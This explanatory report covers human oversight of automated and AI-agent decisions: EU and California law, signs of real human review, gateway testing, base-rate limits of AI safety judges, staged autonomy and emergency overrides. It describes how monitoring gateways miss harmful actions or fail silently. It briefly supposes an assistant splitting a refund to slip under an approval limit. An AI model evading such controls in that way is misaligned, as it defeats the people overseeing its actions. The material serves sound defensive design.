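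The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to set up, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

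The judges were concerned that applicants would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. An applicant could question the lender, but would have weaker rights against the agency, and only the agency knew how the score worked. The judgment therefore puts the duty to explain on the agency. The judges left the German court to examine whether national law provided a valid exception.

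The court's wording seems to cover lenders that do more than copy the score, because a lender can draw strongly on a score and still glance at the application. Adding a person at the end of an automated process therefore may not take it outside Article 22. A $180 refund probably doesn't affect anyone enough for the article to apply, but a score that stops a customer from buying on credit might.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

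Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of these measures into the system, and the deployer puts others in place.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

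- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The list covers information, competence and the power to refuse fairly well. It omits time, although overseers could hardly do what it describes without it. Article 26, which requires deployers to assign the overseers, adds that overseers need training and support.

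Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

The article also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. It specifies what overseers must be able to do, so a company could comply even if its overseers rarely intervene. The duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't cover the refund assistant.

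### California's law on automated firing decisions

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) covers a narrower subject and sets stricter rules for individual decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first such law in the United States.

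Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. The definition covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if it helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people.

If an employer relies primarily on the system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, so the reviewer can, at least on paper, block its use.

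The act has fewer requirements for how the reviewer works. It doesn't set a minimum review time or require any training, and it lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker gets a low productivity score because their barcode scanner keeps failing. A reviewer will confirm the low score if they only reread the scanner data, but may discover the fault if they talk to the worker.

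National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the act doesn't define "primarily relies", and predicts that lawsuits will test the phrase. An employer could argue that a manager mainly used their own judgement and only consulted the score. But once someone has shown that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A record of what the reviewer saw, checked and concluded would therefore be valuable evidence for an employer.

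That clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the employer's duties concern disciplinary or termination decisions. The history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions also covered deactivation, so "deactivation" is probably left over from a draft. A court may have to decide whether the clause covers ordinary firings.

Employees must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must include a human contact but doesn't have to name the reviewer, so the person an employee can question may have had nothing to do with the decision. Employees can also request a description of their own data that the system used.

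The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, in addition to other remedies. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages themselves. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the broader bill vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

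### Signs of real review

Neither law gives an auditor a simple test for whether a person really reviewed a decision. Review time is an obvious place to start, but to measure it, the gateway has to record when the reviewer opened the screen. In the log of the $1,800 refund, 80 minutes passed between the escalation and the approval, but the request may have been waiting for most of that time. If the manager opened the screen at 11:19:50 and approved the refund at 11:20:41, the review took 51 seconds.

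Averages can hide careless reviews. Suppose a manager spends two seconds on each of 99 refunds and leaves the hundredth open during a 50-minute meeting. The average is 32 seconds, about as long as careful volunteers took in the experiment on approval screens, but the median is two seconds. Individual times can mislead too. A manager who has already phoned the carrier may need only a few seconds on the screen, and if the retailer sets a minimum of 30 seconds, some managers will just wait before clicking. A time like Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but longer times aren't strong evidence that the reviewer read it.

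A rejection rate is hard to interpret. If managers never reject anything, they may be approving by habit, or the assistant may be sending them only good proposals. A plausible rate doesn't show that managers are reviewing carefully either. Suppose 30 of 1,000 escalated refunds are wrong. A manager who rejects exactly those 30 and a manager who rejects 30 at random both have a rejection rate of 3 per cent, but the second catches, on average, only about one of the wrong refunds.

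To tell these managers apart, the auditor needs someone to decide a sample of cases again, preferably starting with the rejections. In about 29 of the second manager's 30 rejections, the customer was owed the refund, so checking even five would probably expose the problem. Wrong approvals take more work to find because only about 3 per cent of the second manager's approvals are wrong. A random sample of 100 approvals has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

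Other signs can help the auditor decide where to look:

| Sign | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The manager opened the complaint and the carrier record | They checked the evidence | Opening a record isn't the same as reading it |
| The manager changed some amounts | They judged the refund for themselves | They may trim every refund out of habit |
| The written reasons fit the individual case | They thought about it | A language model can write specific reasons in seconds |
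| Refusals stand | The manager has real power to refuse | Managers may have learned to refuse only what their director would refuse |

The people who decide the sampled cases a second time shouldn't know what the manager chose, because they may defer to it. They should first use the stored copies of what the manager saw, so that they don't blame the manager for missing a delivery that appeared in the records later. But the stored copies include the stale carrier record, so they would also make the $1,800 refund look justified. The auditor also needs to fetch the carrier's current record and, if it differs from the stored one, ask the evidence owner why.

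## Testing a gateway and putting it into service

If the retailer had tested its gateway with an out-of-date carrier record, it might have found the broken link before losing $1,800. Most of the experiments described so far cover one part of a gateway, such as its rules, its model judge or its approval screen. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) tested a complete procedure, from an AI system's recommendation to the firewalls that carry it out.

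### The ZTGuard study

ZTGuard is software that changes a company's network security policy. The policy is always in one of three states, Monitor, Alert or Enforce, and only Enforce blocks traffic or isolates a machine. An AI system can recommend a change of state but can't make one. ZTGuard checks who is asking, what evidence supports the change and whether the rules permit it. It then instructs the firewalls, checks that all of them have reached the new state, and restores the earlier state if any haven't.

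The researchers wrote 36 scenarios for the study, which appeared in November. Fourteen were ordinary changes, ten were changes that should be refused, eight covered rollback, and four tested whether the firewalls reached the same state. Each scenario ran once with ZTGuard and once with a script imitating a human operator, using the same starting state, recommendation and firewall faults both times. The scripts represented cautious, hasty and average operators, and other software simulated two firewall management products, so the study involved no real operators or firewalls.

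Each run received a score from 0 to 1, the average of four measures:

| Measure | What it asks | Scripted operator | ZTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Do the records show how the policy changed state? | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability | Do they identify who acted, and on what evidence? | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Audit completeness | Do they contain all seven required fields? | 0.797 | 0.972 |
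| Rollback | Did any rollback that was needed finish within 60,000 milliseconds? | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Average | | 0.720 | 0.972 |

ZTGuard scored higher in 26 pairs, tied in nine and scored lower in one. In the rollback row, only four scenarios per side produced a timed rollback, and the others got full marks because they needed none. ZTGuard finished three of its four rollbacks in time, and the scripted operator finished one of its four.

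### A refusal with no record, and a late rollback

ZTGuard lost marks in only two scenarios. In one of them, S-024, someone who had not proved their identity tried to switch the policy from Alert to Enforce. ZTGuard correctly blocked the change but kept no record of the attempt, so repeated attempts by an intruder would also have been missing from the log. It scored 0.250, against 0.714 for the scripted operator.

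This mistake is easy to make because code that stops at the first failed check may never reach the line that writes to the log. It is also easy to overlook, because if the retailer sends an unauthenticated refund to its gateway and checks only that no money moved, the test will pass even if nothing was logged. The tester also has to look for the log entry to catch the mistake.

In S-036, the researchers deliberately slowed the connection to the firewalls. ZTGuard's rollback took 120,561 milliseconds, about twice the one-minute limit, and the scripted operator took 143,720 milliseconds. ZTGuard's median rollback took 741 milliseconds, so a drill with healthy connections would have made the limit look ample. The gateway can detect that the limit has passed, alert somebody, and stop sending further changes to that system, but better rollback code can't make a slow firewall respond.

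An average of 0.972 hides both failures. The retailer should therefore require its gateway to pass each test separately.

### Different scoring rules for the two sides

The gap between 0.720 and 0.972 is hard to interpret because Agbedo and Qu scored the two sides differently. For completeness, they scored only ZTGuard's last record but averaged all of the operator's entries. A half-empty entry would therefore lower the operator's score wherever it appeared, but would lower ZTGuard's score only if it came last. For traceability, ZTGuard had to pass an extra test, a cryptographic check of its log.

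They later removed the cryptographic check and, separately, applied the operator's rule about recorded states to ZTGuard. Neither change altered any result, but the other scoring rules still differed. They also tried 286 ways of weighting the four measures. ZTGuard stayed ahead in all of them, by 0.056 when only rollback counted and by 0.500 when only traceability did. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on the choice of weights, but reweighting doesn't correct the unequal scoring.

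The baseline is at least as big a problem. The researchers decided how well their scripted operators kept records, so 0.720 reflects those scripts and may be far from what real analysts would score. The AI recommendations were also unrealistically good. With a threshold of 0.7, attacks always came with a confidence of at least 0.85 and harmless traffic with at most 0.45. Because the AI system was never confidently wrong, the study can't measure how a gateway handles bad recommendations. Agbedo and Qu don't claim that ZTGuard is ready for production. The two failures are probably the most useful part of their study, because any gateway could have the same faults.

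### A test plan for the refund gateway

| Test | What the retailer does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Execution paths | Sends refunds by every route and under every combination of conditions | Each gets the decision that the rules require |
| False blocks | Has staff decide a sample of blocked refunds without seeing the gateway's reasons | Wrong blocks stay below a limit set in advance |
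| Misses | Plants refunds that it knows to be wrong | Written rules stop all that they cover, and the judge's misses stay below a set limit |
| Approval delay | Times escalations, including at night and at weekends | Managers answer 95 per cent within the four-hour hold, and unanswered refunds stay unpaid |
| Complete records | Compares the log with everything the testers sent | Every attempt has a full record, including refusals |
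| Timed undo drills | Cancels refunds during the hold, sometimes over a slow connection | The cancellation beats the payment, or an alarm goes off in time |
| Gateway failure | Stops the policy engine, the log and each evidence source in turn | The gateway pays nothing unchecked and nothing twice |

The number of execution paths grows quickly. With three reasons for a refund, three bands of amounts, evidence that is complete, missing or conflicting, and a gateway that is working or down, the retailer has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations to test. It should also test amounts at the boundaries between bands, such as $5,000 and $5,000.01. A tester should then send a refund straight to the payment system, which should reject it because it lacks the gateway's signed decision.

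Watching ordinary traffic won't cover all these paths. A month of real refunds might never include a disputed $4,000 order during a carrier outage. *Granite* (2025) describes a tool with the same limitation. It observes an automated software workflow to learn which permissions the workflow needs, but it records only what happens on the paths that run, so the researchers triggered every event and condition by hand.

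To test how a gateway handles failures, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stopping the software after an outside effect occurs but before it is recorded. The retailer would shut down the gateway just after the payment company has paid $1,800 but before the log contains "paid". When the gateway restarts, it must find the payment and not send another. The protocol also includes a deliberately naive version of the software that should pay twice. If it pays only once, the testers are interrupting it at the wrong moment. The procedure is sensible, but the book's planned comparison of different systems has not been run, so no results support it. A pass also applies only to the version and settings tested, so the retailer should repeat the test after changing its retries, timeouts or storage.

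### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a gateway checks 100,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. It has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, 0.4 per cent false blocks and 17 per cent misses:

```
Harmless actions blocked     99,950 × 0.004          ≈ 400
Harmful actions stopped      50 × 0.83               = 41.5
Harmful actions let through  50 × 0.17               = 8.5
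Share of blocks correct      41.5 ÷ (41.5 + 399.8)   ≈ 9.4%
```

The gateway stops 41 or 42 harmful actions and lets 8 or 9 through. Fewer than one block in ten is correct, even though the gateway wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to 1. Psychologists call overlooking this imbalance the base-rate fallacy.

The result depends heavily on the share of harmful actions:

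| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Stopped | Let through | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 400 | 1% |
| 50 | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 | 400 | 9% |
| 500 | 415 | 85 | 398 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 6,640 | 1,360 | 368 | 95% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, uses a harmful share of 8 per cent, as in the last row. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of one model judge's alerts were correct when 8.1 per cent of cases were harmful. That judge caught 95.4 per cent of harmful cases and raised false alarms on 5.6 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, with 50 harmful actions in 100,000, it would raise about 5,600 false alarms, and fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what share of its test cases were harmful.

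If the retailer sent all 441 blocked actions to a person for five minutes each, the reviews would take about 37 hours. The reviewer would need to release nine out of ten and could easily start releasing the rest out of habit. Better evidence or narrower rules may help more than a stricter judge, which usually blocks more harmless actions too. Because the sample behind the 17 per cent was small, the number of misses could be anywhere from about 5 to 15.

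### Measuring errors in live traffic

A gateway's log records its decisions but not whether they were right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes this point about block rates, and says that measuring errors takes examples with known answers or an independent review. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10 per cent of coding sessions at the software company Gusto contained a denial, and presents this as evidence that the judge is useful. But errors alone could produce that figure. If each session had 25 harmless actions and the judge wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them, about 10 per cent of sessions would contain a denial (1 − 0.996²⁵).

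Staff can estimate false blocks by reviewing a sample of blocked actions, but misses are much harder to find by sampling. In the example, the gateway allowed more than 99,500 actions, of which 8 or 9 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions has only about an 8 per cent chance of including a harmful one.

The retailer therefore has to plant harmful refunds in a test copy of its systems. If it plants 300 and the gateway stops them all, the gateway's miss rate for refunds of that kind is probably below 1 per cent, since a gateway that missed 1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result (0.99³⁰⁰). The miss rate may be higher for other kinds of refund. Auto mode missed far more when Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so some planted refunds should differ from legitimate ones by a single detail, such as an order number.

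### Three stages of authority

The retailer can limit the cost of mistakes by giving the assistant authority in stages. The figures below are a starting point, and the retailer would need to adjust them to its own losses.

| Stage | Who decides | What permits the next stage | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Staff decide refunds as before, and the gateway records what it would have done | Over four weeks, staff resolve every disagreement, no record is missing, and the planted tests pass | Nothing yet depends on the gateway |
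| Approve each refund | The gateway enforces its rules, and a manager decides on every refund that passes | A second person decides 150 approved refunds again and finds none wrong, and the undo and failure drills pass | A payment with no approval or record returns the gateway to observation |
| Automate one class | The gateway pays refunds for lost parcels up to $200 on its own | Another 150 automatic refunds pass the same review before the limit rises | Too many wrong refunds, missing carrier scans or a new model brings back manual approval |

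A sample of 150 with no wrong refunds is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 2 per cent, because if the rate were 2 per cent, a sample of that size would have no errors only about 5 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

AWS's agent gateway has an observe-only stage, described in *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The engine evaluates a new rule against live requests without enforcing it and counts how often the rule would have changed the decision. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. A rule with a typing error may also produce zero because it never matches anything, so the retailer should also send requests that the rule ought to block. Because the assistant never receives a refusal during this stage, the retailer can't find out whether it would respond to one by splitting a $6,200 refund in two.

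*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes numerical criteria for giving more independence to agents that release software. An agent moves from observation to approved actions after getting 85 per cent of 30 decisions right, and to limited independence after 90 per cent of 50 actions match what approvers want. Broader independence requires 95 per cent success over 100 deployments with no policy violations. Clear numbers are useful, but these samples are small. An agent that gets 26 of 30 decisions right could have a true accuracy of only about 70 per cent. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a run of 100 has only a 5 per cent chance of including one. The criteria can therefore reveal common mistakes but not rare harmful ones. The paper doesn't justify its thresholds, and the results in its table don't match those in its text.

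The choice of measure matters too. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) calculates the share of an agent's outputs that people corrected and also requires a person to authorise each promotion. A correction rate has the same weakness as a manager's rejection rate, so the retailer's second stage relies on a fresh decision by someone else. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends checking that performance is stable across shifts and teams. A good overall average could hide the fact that a night shift approves everything.

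### When to take authority back

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run IT services, recommends revoking a promotion after a material change in the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use. It also suggests that developers sometimes skip the middle stage, where people supervise each change. Of the 22 language-model systems it examined, none worked at that stage, but two acted alone within set limits.

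*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), written by an engineer at Microsoft, describes automatic demotion in a cloud provider's network. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, the agent loses authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Malik reports that the system resolved over 90 per cent of well-understood incidents on its own, but doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of incidents.

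Demotion by category suits the retailer, because a carrier outage is a reason to stop automatic refunds for lost parcels but not for faulty lamps. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, recommends demotion when, for example, a model upgrade worsens results. The retailer could be more cautious and bring back manual approval after every model change until the new version passes the planted tests.

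Taking authority away should be easier than granting it. Under the design in *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a person has to authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy, but reductions need no authorisation. Any support worker who sees strange refunds should be able to pause automatic payments, but only the executive who accepted the risk should be able to restart them.

### Reviewing changes to the rules

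A rule change can invalidate months of testing. Before it takes effect, someone other than its author should review it, test it against last month's refunds, and run it on live traffic without enforcing its decisions. The same process should cover changes to evidence queries, tools and the gateway's own settings.

AWS's gateway shows why settings belong on that list. Two of its controls use the value LOG_ONLY. One logs a single rule's decisions without enforcing them, and the other does the same for every rule in the engine, even those marked as active. An employee trying out one new rule could accidentally switch off the $5,000 limit for every refund. After each change, software should send a test refund of $5,001 and alert somebody if the gateway doesn't refuse it.

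*Granite* describes a policy drawn from observed behaviour as only a proposal, because any misuse during the observation becomes part of the policy. If a support worker gave refunds to friends during that time, a rule that allows whatever staff normally do would allow those refunds too.

### Emergency overrides

In an emergency, someone may need to stop the assistant or bypass the gateway, and the retailer should handle these separately. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the assistant. The stop has to freeze new proposals and refunds already waiting in the four-hour hold, and the retailer should run a drill to confirm that it does.

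Getting round the gateway should be much harder. Suppose the gateway fails for two days before Christmas, with hundreds of customers waiting. Two managers could together open an override that lets named staff pay refunds directly, up to a limit per refund and a total for the day. The override gives the assistant no extra authority. It closes automatically after a few hours, and the payment system keeps a separate record because the gateway's log may be down. Once the gateway is working again, someone who didn't use the override reviews every payment made under it. If staff open the override every week, either a rule is badly designed or the gateway is unreliable.

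### Staff who loosen the rules

People also weaken controls to avoid being interrupted, as many Claude Code users have done. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the share of active command-line users with a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Each rule saves one person some time, but together these rules can remove most of the checks that a company's tests relied on.

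The retailer's support staff can't edit the gateway's rules, but they could avoid the manager's approval required at $1,000 by asking the assistant for two refunds of $600. The gateway should add up refunds on the same order, and a weekly report should count refunds just below $1,000. A sudden cluster at $990 would be a reason to ask staff why they are avoiding the approval. If it's because the manager takes three hours to answer, a second approver may solve the problem. If repeat reviews show that one kind of $1,200 refund is almost always right, the retailer can raise the limit for that kind through the normal process.

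Personal settings can still be useful when they add checks. In Vorwerck's article, an engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each step by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The retailer could likewise let a manager ask to see every refund above $500 but require a full review before anyone raises the threshold above $1,000.
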